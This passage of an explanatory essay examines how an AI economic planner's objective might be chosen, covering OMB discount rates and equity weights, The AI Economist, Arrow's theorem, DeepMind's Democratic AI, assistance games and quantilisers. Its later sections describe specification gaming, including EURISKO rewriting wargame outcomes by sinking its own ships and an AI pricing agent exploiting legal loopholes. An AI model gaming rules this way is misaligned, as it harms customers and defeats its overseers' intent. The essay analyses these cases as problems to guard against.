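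Discounted at a constant 2% a year, a loss of $1,000,000 in a century counts as $138,000 today. At 3% it counts as $52,000, and at 7% as about $1,150. Xie notes in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* that the April draft had proposed 1.7%, which would have made the loss count as $185,000. The change to 2% in November therefore cut that value by a quarter.

The revision also let agencies give more weight to costs and benefits for people on low incomes. The weight on a group was

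(group's income / national median income)^(−1.4),

which is what the formula for inequality aversion gives when ε is 1.4. A dollar counted 2.6 times for households on half the median income and 0.38 times for those on twice the median. For two households on $200,000 and $20,000 a year, like the ones competing for the last unit of power, the poorer one's dollar would count 25 times as much as the richer one's.

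Supporters had wanted something like this for years. Equitable Growth (2023), a research organisation that commented on the draft, complained that agencies rarely analysed meaningfully who gains and who loses, although past presidents had discussed the need for such analysis. Viscusi, an economist who reviewed the draft for OMB, recommended a higher discount rate and no weights.

One objection is that weights can block projects that would benefit everybody. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* argues that the weights could cause substantial inefficiency when agencies apply them to property losses. Suppose a $300,000 wall would prevent $600,000 of flood damage to homes whose owners earn twice the median, and taxpayers on the median income would pay for it. The weights reduce the benefit to $227,000, so an agency would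 reject the wall. Yet the owners could pay for it themselves and still be $300,000 better off. Taxpayers shouldn't buy the wall, but an AI that considered only the weighted total might never suggest charging the owners.

The same article warns of unequal protection from deadly risks. Poorer people would usually pay less for safety because they have less money, and OMB assumed that the weights would exactly offset this, so that everyone's life counted equally. But if the amount people would pay for safety rises only in proportion to income, someone on half the median income would pay half as much, and a weight of 2.6 would make their safety count about 30% more than that of someone on the median. The safety of someone on twice the median would count about 24% less. Many people who want poorer families to get more help with bills would not want a planner to value lives this way.

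OMB (2023) intended to update the discount rate every three years, with the next revision due in 2026. It never got that far. In January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the 2023 version and bring back the one from 2003. Fourteen months after the revision, the official rates were 7% and 3% again, and the weights were gone. (The 2003 guidance does allow agencies to try a lower rate as an extra test when a rule affects later generations.)

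The episode partly supports Parson, since it shows that a government can write down a discount rate and an inequality parameter, invite comments and publish the result. But officials who use the circular can still decide against what the analysis recommends. An AI that ran the economy would have acted on the change, perhaps by stopping work on half-built sea walls and resuming it after the next election.

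### An AI that set taxes

Researchers have also given welfare functions to AI planners in simulated economies. In the best-known early attempt, *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) trained a planner to set income taxes. Four or ten simulated workers moved around a small grid, gathering wood and stone, trading them, and building houses for coins. They differed in how much they earned per house, so the least skilled mostly sold materials and the most skilled built. Each worker learned by trial and error to get as many coins as possible for as little effort as possible.

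The planner set tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each of ten simulated years, and everyone received an equal share of the revenue. The planner could see incomes but not skills. It learned by trial and error, which is difficult when workers keep changing their behaviour in response. The researchers therefore let the workers practise without taxes first, then phased taxes in.

In one set of runs, the planner maximised equality multiplied by productivity. With four workers, it scored 12% higher than a tax based on the work of the economist Emmanuel Saez, whose formula calculates rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to tax. An earlier version, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported 16%. In other runs the planner maximised a weighted average of the workers' wellbeing, and the gain was 8%. In a fuller preprint by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021),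 the gains with ten workers were smaller, at 8.6% for the first objective and about 2% for the second.

The preprint also attributes the Saez formula's weaker results to its assumption that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anybody else. In the simulation, a higher rate on top incomes made the best builder buy less wood and stone, so the poorest workers earned less although they never paid that rate. The AI planner's taxes were unusual, with the highest rates on middle incomes and lower ones on either side. Rich workers learned to bunch their income into certain years to reduce their tax, but the planner still did better than the formula.

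"Equality times productivity" sounds like an even compromise, but it isn't one. Productivity is the total number of coins. With two workers, equality is 1 minus the gap between their incomes divided by the total. Multiply the two and the result is the total minus the gap, which is always twice the poorer worker's income. Incomes of 100 and 20 score 40, and so do 20 and 20, or a million and 20. With four workers, the formula works out as

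2c₁ + (4/3)c₂ + (2/3)c₃ + 0c₄,

where c₁ is the poorest worker's income and c₄ the richest's. An extra coin for the richest worker counts for nothing unless taxes or trade pass some of it on. The weights depend only on rank, so the poorest worker's coin counts three times as much as the third-ranked worker's whether the gap between them is one coin or a thousand. Effort doesn't count at all, and a coin from a pleasant hour is worth the same as a coin from an exhausting day.

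This may be a defensible view of society, but few readers would guess it from the name. The choice also affects how existing taxes compare. Zheng and colleagues found that the Saez tax always scored higher than a simplified version of the US federal income tax on weighted wellbeing, while the federal tax often scored higher on equality times productivity. A government that commissioned a study of which tax is better could therefore get either answer, depending on which welfare function the researchers chose.

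Zheng and colleagues warned that their conclusions were not meant for real economies, and later researchers have mostly tried to make the simulated people or their problems more realistic. *LLM Economist* (2025) applies the approach to larger populations of agents played by language models. That could make the agents' responses to a tax more realistic, but it doesn't help anyone choose the planner's objective.

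*Deep mechanism design* considers planners in situations such as a shared fishery, where people can overfish until the stock collapses or hold back so that it survives. A planner that rewards restraint or penalises greed can steer them towards the better outcome. Choosing an objective is easier here than with taxes, because everyone does better if the fish survive, whatever value of ε they favour. People disagree again when the planner has to decide how to share the catch.

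### Are four numbers enough?

Parson concluded that defining social welfare "might be much less difficult than widely assumed", though he thought the high stakes were a reason to be sceptical. He had a point about public debate, because voters can't review millions of taxes and subsidies but could follow an argument over whether a dollar should count five times as much for someone with a fifth of the income.

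They may not even need to agree on exact values. Given a choice between incomes of 100 and 20 and incomes of 60 and 40, everyone with an ε above 0.7 prefers 60 and 40, so a legislature split between 1 and 2 could make that choice without settling on a value. Builders could have the AI calculate each decision across the range of values that people find reasonable and refer it to humans only if the answers differ. The answers will often differ for costs a century away, though, since reasonable people have defended discount rates that put the present value of the same cost at $249,000 and at $4,700.

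But much of the difficulty lies outside the four numbers. Parson could reduce the problem to them only because he had already assigned the hardest part, working out what is good for each person, to assistants that don't exist. He had also already chosen to measure social welfare as a sum of wellbeing. Inequality aversion, risk aversion and the discount rate are linked, so voters who change one for a good reason may get an unwanted result from another.

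The list also leaves out whom to count. The 2023 circular gave guidance on when American agencies could include a regulation's effects on other countries, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. Viscusi wanted agencies that included these effects to report the benefits to Americans separately. In climate policy, the choice of whom to count can matter as much as the discount rate, because most of the people harmed by American emissions live in other countries.

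The designer must also decide how to compare populations of different sizes, because an AI that sets the price of housing and childcare will influence how many children people have. If it maximises the sum of ln c, it will choose 200 people on an income of 50 over 100 people on an income of 100, since the totals are 782 and 461. If it maximises the average, it will choose the smaller, richer population. Under the sum, the unit of money affects decisions when the population can change, though not when it is fixed. A person with $500 a year adds 6.2 to the total if the AI counts in dollars, but subtracts 0.7 if it counts in thousands of dollars. A programmer who picks a unit for convenience therefore also sets the income below which an additional person lowers the total.

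## Who should decide what the AI maximises, and can they agree?

A programmer's choice of unit shouldn't determine whether an extra person makes a country better off. Most people probably want citizens or their representatives to choose an AI planner's objective. But citizens want different things, and a fair vote between three objectives can fail to produce a winner.

### A vote that goes in a circle

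Suppose a country has three equally large groups of voters, and its planner can give priority to growth, equality or clean air.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Growth | Equality | Clean air |
| Group 2 | Equality | Clean air | Growth |
| Group 3 | Clean air | Growth | Equality |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer growth to equality, so growth wins that vote by two to one. Groups 1 and 2 prefer equality to clean air, so equality wins by the same margin. But groups 2 and 3 prefer clean air to growth, so clean air beats growth. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle even though each group's ranking is consistent, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

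If a parliament votes in two rounds, the order of the votes determines the result. If it first votes on growth against equality, growth wins and then loses to clean air. If it first votes on equality against clean air, equality wins and then loses to growth. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the objective. A parliament can tolerate some inconsistency because it passes one law at a time, but an AI that maximises an objective needs a ranking without cycles. Otherwise it could always find a plan that ranks above the one it has chosen.

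A better voting rule might seem to be the answer. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn each person's ranking of the options into a ranking for society. His theorem, in its later and better-known form, concerns five conditions:

- The rule works whatever rankings people have.
- It ranks all the options, without circles.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, society's ranking puts it higher.
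- Society's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- Nobody is a dictator, whose preferences always become society's.

Arrow proved that when there are at least three options and two voters, no rule meets all five conditions.

Majority voting fails the second condition. Suppose the country instead gives two points to each group's first choice and one to its second. All three objectives get 3 points, which is a tie but not a circle. Now suppose group 3 moves growth from second place to first. Growth rises to 4 points while equality stays at 3. Society now ranks growth above equality although no group has changed how it ranks those two, which breaks the fourth condition.

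Arrow showed that no voting rule works for every possible set of opinions. A vote can still work for some, and growth would win easily if group 3 agreed with group 1. But the builders of a planner can't know what opinions people will have in twenty years.

### Three ways out, and what they cost

Arrow's rules use only rankings, which don't reveal how much people gain or lose. The economist Amartya Sen showed in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that it doesn't help to learn how strongly each person feels if nobody can compare one person's feelings with another's. If such comparisons are possible, many rules become available. Suppose we could measure each group's wellbeing under each objective on a common scale:

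| | Growth | Equality | Clean air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Group 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Group 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 16 | 15 | 13 |
| Worst-off group | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The groups rank the objectives as before, but there is no longer a circle. An AI that maximises total wellbeing will choose growth, and one that maximises the wellbeing of the worst-off group will choose equality.

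Someone still has to choose between those two rules and supply the common scale that Robbins thought observation couldn't provide. Arrow wrote in 1951 that adding one person's utility to another's "seems to make no sense", but he accepted the utilitarian approach for the purposes of a 1978 paper, as *What is the general Welfare?* (Manski, 2025) points out. The scale also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If group 2 claims that equality is worth 8 to it instead of 6, the total for equality rises to 17 and growth loses.

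John Harsanyi took a different route in 1955. He assumed that each person makes consistent choices between gambles, in the sense that the value of a gamble is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. He assumed that society should choose between gambles in the same way, and that if everyone is indifferent between two prospects, society should be too. From these assumptions he proved that social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

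W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + …

In outline, the proof starts from the condition that society is indifferent whenever everyone is, so W can depend only on people's utilities. If a fair coin decides between two policies, each person's utility for the toss is the average of her utilities for the two policies, and society's value for the toss must be the average of its values for them. The formula for W must therefore give the average of society's two values when each person's two utilities are averaged. Only a weighted sum, possibly plus a constant, does this.

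Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine each person's weight. We could multiply Bob's utility by ten and divide his weight by ten without changing any decision, so "equal weights" has no meaning until someone puts people's utilities on a common scale. The theorem also requires everyone to agree on the probabilities of outcomes, and voters rarely agree on those for economic policy.

The assumption about society is the most controversial. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a medicine that Ann and Bob need equally. Many people would rather toss a coin than give it to Ann. But on Harsanyi's assumptions the toss is worth the average of the two outcomes, so it can't be better than both. Manski notes that Americans accept some policies that give people equal chances but unequal results, such as random tax audits and the Vietnam draft lottery. They usually expect equal results as well. For example,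 people with the same income and deductions must pay the same federal income tax. An AI that followed Harsanyi's formula would ignore the value people place on equal chances and equal results, unless it counted this as part of their utilities.

The third escape is to vote on one number at a time. Suppose three groups of equal size want inequality aversion, ε, to be 0.5, 1 and 2 respectively, and everyone likes a value less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. The second and third groups would then vote for 1 over any lower value, and the first and second would vote for 1 over any higher value, so 1 wins. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the middle voter's choice always wins in such cases.

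This works poorly when the numbers interact. The discount rate, for example, is roughly δ + ε × g, where δ is the reduction for the passage of time and g is growth. Suppose growth is 2% a year:

| Voters | ε | δ | Discount rate they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 1% | 3% |
| Group 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 1% |
| Group 3 | 2 | 0% | 4% |

If the three groups voted separately on each parameter, they would choose an ε of 1 and a δ of 0%, which give a discount rate of 2%. But two of the groups wanted at least 3%.

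The country could vote on both numbers together, but majority votes may then go in circles again. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that when voters choose several numbers at once and no combination beats all others, someone who controls the order of votes can lead the majority from almost any combination to any other.

### Ragnar Frisch's interviews

Asking politicians what the AI should maximise seems simpler than asking voters. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch spent many years working on models for national planning. To find the best plan, a model needed a *preference function*, a formula that ranks possible outcomes. Frisch thought economists should get it by interviewing the people in charge.

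He wanted the interviewer to ask about results without regard to whether the economy could produce them. Suppose a finance minister has to choose between 3% unemployment with 2% inflation and 2% unemployment with 4% inflation. The interviewer changes the inflation figure in the second option until the minister finds the two equally good, say at 5%.

A simple preference function might measure how bad a result is by u² + k × i², where u is unemployment and i is inflation. The minister's answer means that 9 + 4k = 4 + 25k, so k is about 0.24. The formula now predicts her other answers. For example, if inflation would otherwise be zero, she should accept inflation of up to about 7% to cut unemployment from 4% to 2%. If she refuses, the interviewer has to revise the formula.

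Frisch published a procedure for calculating a function of this general type in 1961. In his Nobel lecture, *From Utopian Theory to Practical Applications* (1970), he added a stage in which the economist would put the function into the model, show the politicians the resulting plan, and adjust the function if they said the plan wasn't what they wanted.

The French economist Maurice Allais objected to the approach at a 1963 Vatican conference. He didn't think political authorities should decide society's preferences, and he doubted that a politician who knew no econometrics could put numbers on them. Frisch replied, in the proceedings *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, that he used the Santa Claus questions precisely because politicians don't know econometrics. He added that nobody had yet invented a way of steering an economy except politics, and that he accepted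 a political authority "whatever its nature may be".

Frisch's answer about the questions is convincing, but his answer about authority is incomplete. His method would capture a dictator's preferences as accurately as a parliament's. It also assumes there is one authority to interview. Interviewing 150 members of parliament would produce 150 formulas, and combining them would raise Arrow's problem again.

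Frisch was still promoting the idea in 1971, but no government seems to have let such a formula choose its policies. Norway's governments did use large economic models, mainly to work out the consequences of policies that ministers were considering. Politicians had good reasons not to adopt a formula. Opponents can easily attack a minister who admits that she would accept more unemployment to get lower inflation. A formula would also require parties to agree about choices they may never face, whereas they can pass a budget together even if they support it for different reasons.

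*How can the preferences of policy makers be operationalised* describes a later attempt at the idea, in which economists used a survey of Slovenian politicians to design objectives for a model of the country's economy. They tried three ways of including the answers and calculated the best fiscal policies up to 2030 for each. The work remained an exercise in economic modelling, much as Frisch's did.

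### Training an AI to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind and several universities tried to avoid using a formula for social welfare. They trained an AI to design rules for sharing money, and its objective was to win votes.

Four people played an investment game over ten rounds. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same smaller amount, between 2 and 8, though in some games all four received 10. Players kept some coins and put the rest into a common fund, which grew by 60%. A rule then divided the fund among the players.

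Suppose the players have 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins and put in everything, so the fund grows from 16 to 25.6. Koster and colleagues compared three standard rules:

- The *strict egalitarian* rule gives everyone 6.4 coins. Each player gets back only 0.4 of a coin for every coin she puts in, so she does better by keeping her money and living off the others.
- The *libertarian* rule gives players 1.6 times what they put in, which is 16 coins for the richest and 3.2 for each of the others. Everyone has a reason to invest, but the inequality remains.
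- The *liberal egalitarian* rule pays players according to the proportion of their own coins that they put in. Everyone put in 100%, so everyone gets 6.4. The richest player would have done better to keep her 10 coins.

Training the AI on live players would have taken too long, so the researchers recorded thousands of people playing and trained neural networks to imitate them. These virtual players voted according to how much each rule paid them relative to the coins they started with, because this had best predicted how real people voted. The AI tested rules on the virtual players and learned which ones won the most votes. New groups of people then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, and voted on which to play again for money.

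| Rival | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66% |
| Libertarian | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| A rule by an AI trained on selfish virtual players | 57% |
| Human referees | 62% |

The AI's rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, except that players got almost nothing back unless they put in about half their coins. This punished players who relied on others' contributions. Its advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule disappeared in the most unequal games, where it got 47% of the votes, too close to half to show a real difference.

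The human referees were 61 former players who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote they won. They gave too little to poorer players who had put in most of what they had.

The AI trained on selfish virtual players learned a cruder strategy of paying mainly the three poorer players, who had three of the four votes. But the richest player soon stopped investing and the whole group earned less, so even the poorer players had reason to vote against it.

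### Does winning the vote make a rule fair?

After trying the options with real money at stake, most players voted for the AI's rule over the alternatives. Their votes are better evidence than a survey about hypothetical taxes. But the AI learned from virtual players who voted according to their own payouts, so it had no information about what anyone thought they or others deserved.

Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" but think it is less serious here, because the disadvantaged outnumbered the advantaged in the game, as they do in most countries. But the richest player's protection from the other three came from her ability to stop investing, which would hurt them all, rather than from voting. Someone too ill to work has no investment to withhold. If three healthy players voted for a rule that pays almost nothing to people who put in little, it would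 win by three to one and leave her with almost nothing.

The vote also differed from an ordinary election in that the rule with the most votes didn't automatically win. If three of the four players voted for the AI's rule, the group had a 75% chance of playing it again, as if one player had been picked at random and her vote followed. This gives each player a reason to vote honestly, since voting for the rule she likes less can only reduce her chance of getting the one she prefers. A country is unlikely to choose its tax system this way, and under most other procedures people may gain by voting tactically.

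The design also helped to avoid the circles that arise when people simply vote on how to divide a sum of money, where a new majority can overturn any division. If Ann and Bob split everything, Carol can offer Bob a little more to join her instead. In this experiment, the AI had to treat players with the same coins and the same investment alike, so it couldn't offer one poorer player a deal at another's expense. Koster and colleagues also used the virtual players to run a tournament between many mixtures of the three standard rules, and the liberal egalitarian rule came out strongest. Real tax laws, however, contain many clauses that favour one small group, so legislators have far more ways to build a new majority.

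Later work removed some of the researchers' own influence. *Deep mechanism design*, a 2025 review by many of the same people, describes a method that starts with a random rule. People play two games under it and vote for the one they preferred, and the AI learns a slightly more popular rule from virtual copies of them. New people then play under that rule. After about seven cycles, the AI's rule was more popular than strong rules that people had designed. The cycles are needed because training the AI requires information about how people behave under a good rule, which nobody can observe until the rule exists.

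The review acknowledges some unsolved problems. Players who know that their behaviour will train the AI could act differently to influence the result. Votes also do not capture everything that makes a decision democratic, since citizens debate, elect representatives and rely on institutions.

Some of this research trains the AI to maximise something other than votes. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) gave a planner resources to hand out to players, who could return them with interest or keep them. The researchers trained the planner to maximise the players' total return, an objective they chose without a vote by the players.

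In 2022 Koster and colleagues described their method as a way to design policies, not to let AI govern. Elected representatives would still decide whether to adopt the policies.

### Who should set the numbers?

Parson reduced Max's welfare function to four parameters partly so that ordinary democratic bodies could choose them. In *Max*, he suggests that a legislature could write their values into law and revise them from time to time. Candidates could argue about them in elections, or a jury of randomly selected citizens could set them. He also considers an expert agency that would follow broad aims set by the legislature.

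A jury would need to be large to reflect the country's views reliably. If 40% of a country wants a high ε, a random jury of 12 has about a 16% chance of containing a majority that wants one, while a jury of 100 has a chance below 2%. Jurors can at least spend weeks on a question that most voters would consider for a few minutes.

Parson saw capture as the biggest risk. One of Max's main jobs is to stop companies from making money through market power, but control of its objective would be worth more than control of any single market. Someone who diverted a thousandth of the output of a $30 trillion economy would gain $30 billion a year. Max's reputation as a neutral machine could also help to hide the diversion.

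Parson's partial defence is that a few broad numbers are hard to rig for a particular company. No value of ε gives a tax break to one oil firm, for example. But the weight on the environment affects every oil firm at once, and an industry can lobby as a group. Someone must also estimate how much harm oil does before the four numbers can be used to set the tax on a barrel. A lobbyist who can't change the weight on clean air could achieve much the same by getting officials to halve the estimate of deaths from smoke, and far fewer people would notice. Parson recognised the danger of quiet influence over these technical steps, and recommended openness, vigilance and a way for people harmed by Max's decisions to seek redress. These safeguards are sensible, but democratic control of the four numbers doesn't provide them.

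The economist Maximilian Kasy wants democratic control to reach much further. In *The Political Economy of AI*, Kasy (2024) points out that an AI maximises one measurable objective while people have many conflicting ones, so almost anything it does will create winners and losers. Because companies mainly pursue profit, he doesn't expect them to protect the losers without outside pressure, for example from workers who can strike, journalists and campaigners who can start a boycott, and governments that can tax, legislate and sue. He also values self-determination for its own sake. He therefore argues that the people affected by an AI's decisions should control its objective, along with the data and computers it depends on, at many levels of society as well as in national elections.

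Kasy's framework lets us test who has power now by working backwards from a government's policy to the weights it places on different people, much as Negishi did for markets. If a government adopts a measure that gives Ann €100 and costs Bob €150, it is acting as if a euro for Ann counts at least one and a half times as much as a euro for Bob. Kasy suggests that such weights measure whose interests a government serves. They are easier to obtain than weights from Frisch's interviews, but an AI that learned its objective from past policies would copy the results of past lobbying.

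If companies can't be trusted with other people's interests, as Kasy argues, it isn't clear why an electorate can be trusted with the interests of people outside it. A planner's discount rate, for example, matters most to people who aren't yet born, but today's voters gain from setting it high. Kasy asks whether foreigners, future generations and animals should count, but giving control to "those affected" doesn't help those who can't take part in the decision. A democracy can appoint someone to speak for them, but it would still be asking living voters to vote against their own interests.

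### What if people can't even agree on the words?

The United States Constitution says the government should promote the "general Welfare", but neither it nor any later law or Supreme Court decision defines the term. Manski argues that economists have defined welfare using convenient assumptions, usually that everyone has similar preferences and cares only about themselves. He wants them to use welfare functions that reflect what people actually care about, including how well off others are.

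Writing an objective as a formula can expose disagreements between people who describe it in the same words. Suppose a drug cures 80% of patients in one group and 40% in another. If doctors treat half of each group, they cure 40% of the first and 20% of the second. To cure the same proportion of each, they must treat twice as large a share of the second group. If two politicians promise "health equity", one may mean equal treatment rates and the other equal cure rates, and an AI couldn't satisfy both.

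Some things people care about don't deserve weight in the AI's objective. Manski acknowledges that some citizens want more inequality, or want others to suffer discrimination. If a town dislikes one family, an AI that counts the whole town's preferences may give the family less because of it. Manski quotes the economist Marc Fleurbaey, who notes that economists usually leave out feelings about other people so that nobody's share depends on how much others like or resent them. The AI's builders could count only the generous feelings, but then they would be deciding for the citizens which preferences are acceptable.

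The philosopher Iason Gabriel, who works at DeepMind, starts from this kind of disagreement in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argues that even someone who had found the true moral theory couldn't persuade everyone else of it, and would be dominating them by building it into a powerful AI. He therefore looks for principles that people with different moral views could each accept as fair, and considers three ways to find them.

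One approach Gabriel considers is to look for principles that people already share for different reasons. Human rights are his best candidate, because religious and secular traditions on several continents support them. But the rights with the widest support mostly forbid things, such as violence, and don't give an AI something to aim for. Rights to food or health care give more guidance but have less support. Gabriel also discusses a review of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, which found that they were converging on principles such as fairness and privacy. But these words meant different things in different guidelines, and a large share of the guidelines came from companies. Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were poorly represented.

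Gabriel next suggests using John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people imagine choosing principles without knowing who they will be or what they will believe. He thinks they would want AI to be safe, would probably want humans to keep some control over it, and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from it and those who lose. They might even insist that it bring the greatest benefit to the worst off.

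That last step is seriously doubtful, because Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment and reached a different answer. If you have an equal chance of being in any of the three groups whose wellbeing we could measure, growth gives you the highest average, 16/3, so Harsanyi would choose it. Rawls didn't let people behind the veil assume equal chances, and argued that they would protect themselves against the worst result. They would then choose equality, where the worst-off group gets 4 instead of 1. The veil stops people from favouring themselves but doesn't settle how cautious they should be, so they could still disagree about how much caution to build into the AI's objective.

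Gabriel's remaining option is to combine people's views, either by continuously adding up their preferences or by having them discuss and vote on the AI's basic principles. He is wary of adding up preferences because of results like Arrow's impossibility theorem. He prefers voting because people who vote for a principle have actually endorsed it, though he recognises that they would also need to agree on how to vote. He adds that the process should allow for nearly everyone being wrong, as people in the past were about many injustices.

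People can probably agree on some limits more easily than on an objective. The country's three groups could all agree to forbid the planner from cutting off power to a house where someone depends on an oxygen machine, even if they never agreed on how much growth to give up for cleaner air.

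## Can an AI run markets without a complete objective?

People run shops, auctions and central banks without ranking every possible outcome. They work from a rough goal and some rules, and when those don't settle a decision, they rely on custom, ask somebody or wait to see what happens. Researchers have proposed several ways for an AI to do the same. Most of these methods suit an AI that runs a shop better than one that steers a whole economy.

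### Filling the gaps in a contract

A grocer agrees to pay a farmer $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. The contract doesn't mention hurricanes or rot. But if a hurricane destroys the crop, the grocer won't expect delivery, and if the peas are rotten, the farmer shouldn't expect payment. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* uses this kind of example to show why contracts can't list every case. Nobody can foresee everything, and writing a clause for each unlikely event costs more than it is worth. Courts also can't verify some things, such as whether a manager did her best. Sometimes people leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later and would rather renegotiate or let a judge decide then.

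Law and custom fill most of these gaps. Suppose a worker earns a fixed amount for each box she carries across a room, and one day there is a vase in her way. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks round it because if she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose future work or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over.

A penalty for breaking vases wouldn't solve this. The boxes might hold medical equipment for badly injured patients, in which case nobody would care about a vase. Or the vase might be sacred to the patients. The paper therefore suggests that an AI needs to work out what the people around it would consider wrong in each situation, and count their disapproval against an action even if nobody would punish it. In unclear cases, it would need the equivalent of a lawyer to ask.

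Judging by the workplace tests, current language models seem better at predicting disapproval than at acting on it.

The best argument for this approach is that human trade already depends on customs. But customs can be unjust. If a town's shopkeepers had always turned one family away, an AI that learned from the shopkeepers would turn that family away too. Customs also take time to develop, and no town has one for how often a single AI may change the prices in every shop.

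Another remedy comes from contract theory. An owner who can't specify everything a manager should do can sell her the firm, so that she bears the consequences of whatever the contract left out. The equivalent for an AI is a reward based on wider results. The paper's example is a photo-tagging system that loses reward if its mistakes drive users away or bring bad publicity. A grocer's AI with such a reward might not raise the price of water during a flood. It would still ignore any harm that doesn't affect the shop's business, such as noise that wakes people who don't buy there.

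### An AI that is unsure what people want

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) described what researchers now call an *assistance game*. A person and an AI receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what it depends on. The AI therefore has a reason to watch the person, ask questions and accept correction.

Suppose the grocers' AI is considering a higher price for bottled water during a flood. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the owners would welcome the increase, which they would value at $1,000, and a 30% chance that they would hate it and count it as a $1,500 loss. If the AI raises the price without asking, the expected value is 0.7 × 1,000 − 0.3 × 1,500 = $250. If it asks first and raises the price only when they agree, the expected value is $700. Asking therefore adds $450, but it would add nothing if the AI were already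 certain of the owners' wishes.

The advantage depends on reliable answers. If the owners give the wrong answer more than about 39% of the time, perhaps because they are busy with the flood, the AI does better by ignoring them.

An AI can also learn from what people choose. A common model assumes that the probability of a choice c is proportional to

exp(β × U(c)),

where U is how much the person values the choice and β is how reliably she picks what she values. If trout is worth one point more to her than bread, she picks trout 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3. But the formula gives the same probabilities if both U and β change sign. Her choices fit a woman who likes trout and usually gets what she wants, and equally well a woman who hates trout and usually gets what she doesn't want. The AI has to assume that people are at least roughly sensible before it can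 learn anything about their wishes.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people often have no fixed preferences to find, but work out what they want by weighing reasons, with results that can change with the situation. They think learning a reward from people suits only narrow tasks, where people are willing to measure everything they care about on one scale.

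The problem is harder with several principals, because their payoffs differ. Suppose Ann wants two night deliveries and Bob wants eight. If the AI averages their answers, both have a reason to exaggerate, like the households that reported their losses to Max. A single principal has no such reason, because lying to the AI would only defeat her own purposes.

Even if Ann and Bob are both honest, they still want different things. Asking more questions helps an AI that doesn't know what people want, but here the AI would know and still have to choose between them.

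### Profit within the law

A simpler approach is to let the AI maximise profit with the law as a constraint (philosophers call this a *side constraint*). Its main attraction is that legislators have already set many of the limits the AI needs. They can ban deliveries after 11 p.m. without first agreeing on how much a quiet night is worth.

The weakness is that an AI will look for the most profitable thing the law allows. Suppose a state caps the price of bottled water at $3 once the governor declares an emergency. An AI that obeys the law could raise the price to $6 when the forecast worsens and cut it to $3 when the declaration comes. As in the theorem about omitted attributes, the AI can sacrifice whatever the rules leave out.

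Legislators can close each loophole after it appears, but there may always be another. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations and the impact on financial stability* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) describes EURISKO, an AI that beat human players at a naval wargame in the 1980s. It sank its own slowest ships so that the rest of its fleet could manoeuvre better. The organisers changed the rules after each of its three victories and eventually told its creator not to come back. A government would find it harder to remove an AI that ran half the country's shops.

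Danielsson and Uthemann expect the most common misuse of AI in finance to come from employees who harm society, and sometimes their own employer, without breaking the law. Pricing software that raises prices without an agreement between rivals may also be legal.

The law is often unclear, too, so the AI has to judge what it allows. If an AI may act whenever it thinks an action is at least 90% likely to be legal, and it takes 1,000 actions that only just pass this test, about 100 of them will be illegal.

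Enforcement is a further problem. Hadfield and Koh point out that courts rarely hold people liable for things they couldn't foresee or prevent. An owner who told her agent only to make $1 million might therefore escape liability for how it did so. Legislators could require every agent to have a registered owner who is liable for whatever it does. They could also make the agent a legal person, like a company, with assets that a court can seize. Either change would give someone a reason to care about the law but wouldn't help where there is no law to enforce.

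### Choosing at random from the best tenth

The grocers could also limit how hard the AI optimises by having it pick at random from the most profitable of their old pricing plans. AI researchers call such a system a *quantiliser*, an idea Jessica Taylor described in *Quantilizers* (2016).

Suppose 1,000 old plans earn $1, $2, $3 and so on up to $1,000 a day. The most profitable plan is to refuse every refund, which costs customers $3,000 a day, and the others do no harm. The AI has data only on the profits.

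| How the AI picks a plan | Average profit a day | Average harm a day |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | $500.50 | $3 |
| At random from the best 100 | $950.50 | $30 |
| At random from the best 10 | $995.50 | $300 |
| Always the best | $1,000 | $3,000 |

Picking from the best tenth gives the grocers 95% of the highest possible profit with 1% of the harm. But an AI told to accept any plan that earns at least $900 could choose the harmful plan every time, because that plan also qualifies.

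Even a rare harm becomes more likely the more often the AI chooses a plan. If it picks a new plan from the best tenth each day, it has a 63% chance of using the harmful plan at least once in 100 days. That may be tolerable if the harm only leads to refunds, but not if it would ruin the shop for good. A quantiliser also can't produce a plan better than anything people have tried.

To run markets without a complete objective, an AI needs, above all, a record of ordinary actions that were mostly safe. Grocers have such a record for bread prices, but an AI planning an entire economy would not, because nobody has ever set all of a country's taxes and subsidies at once.

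### Paying sellers for results

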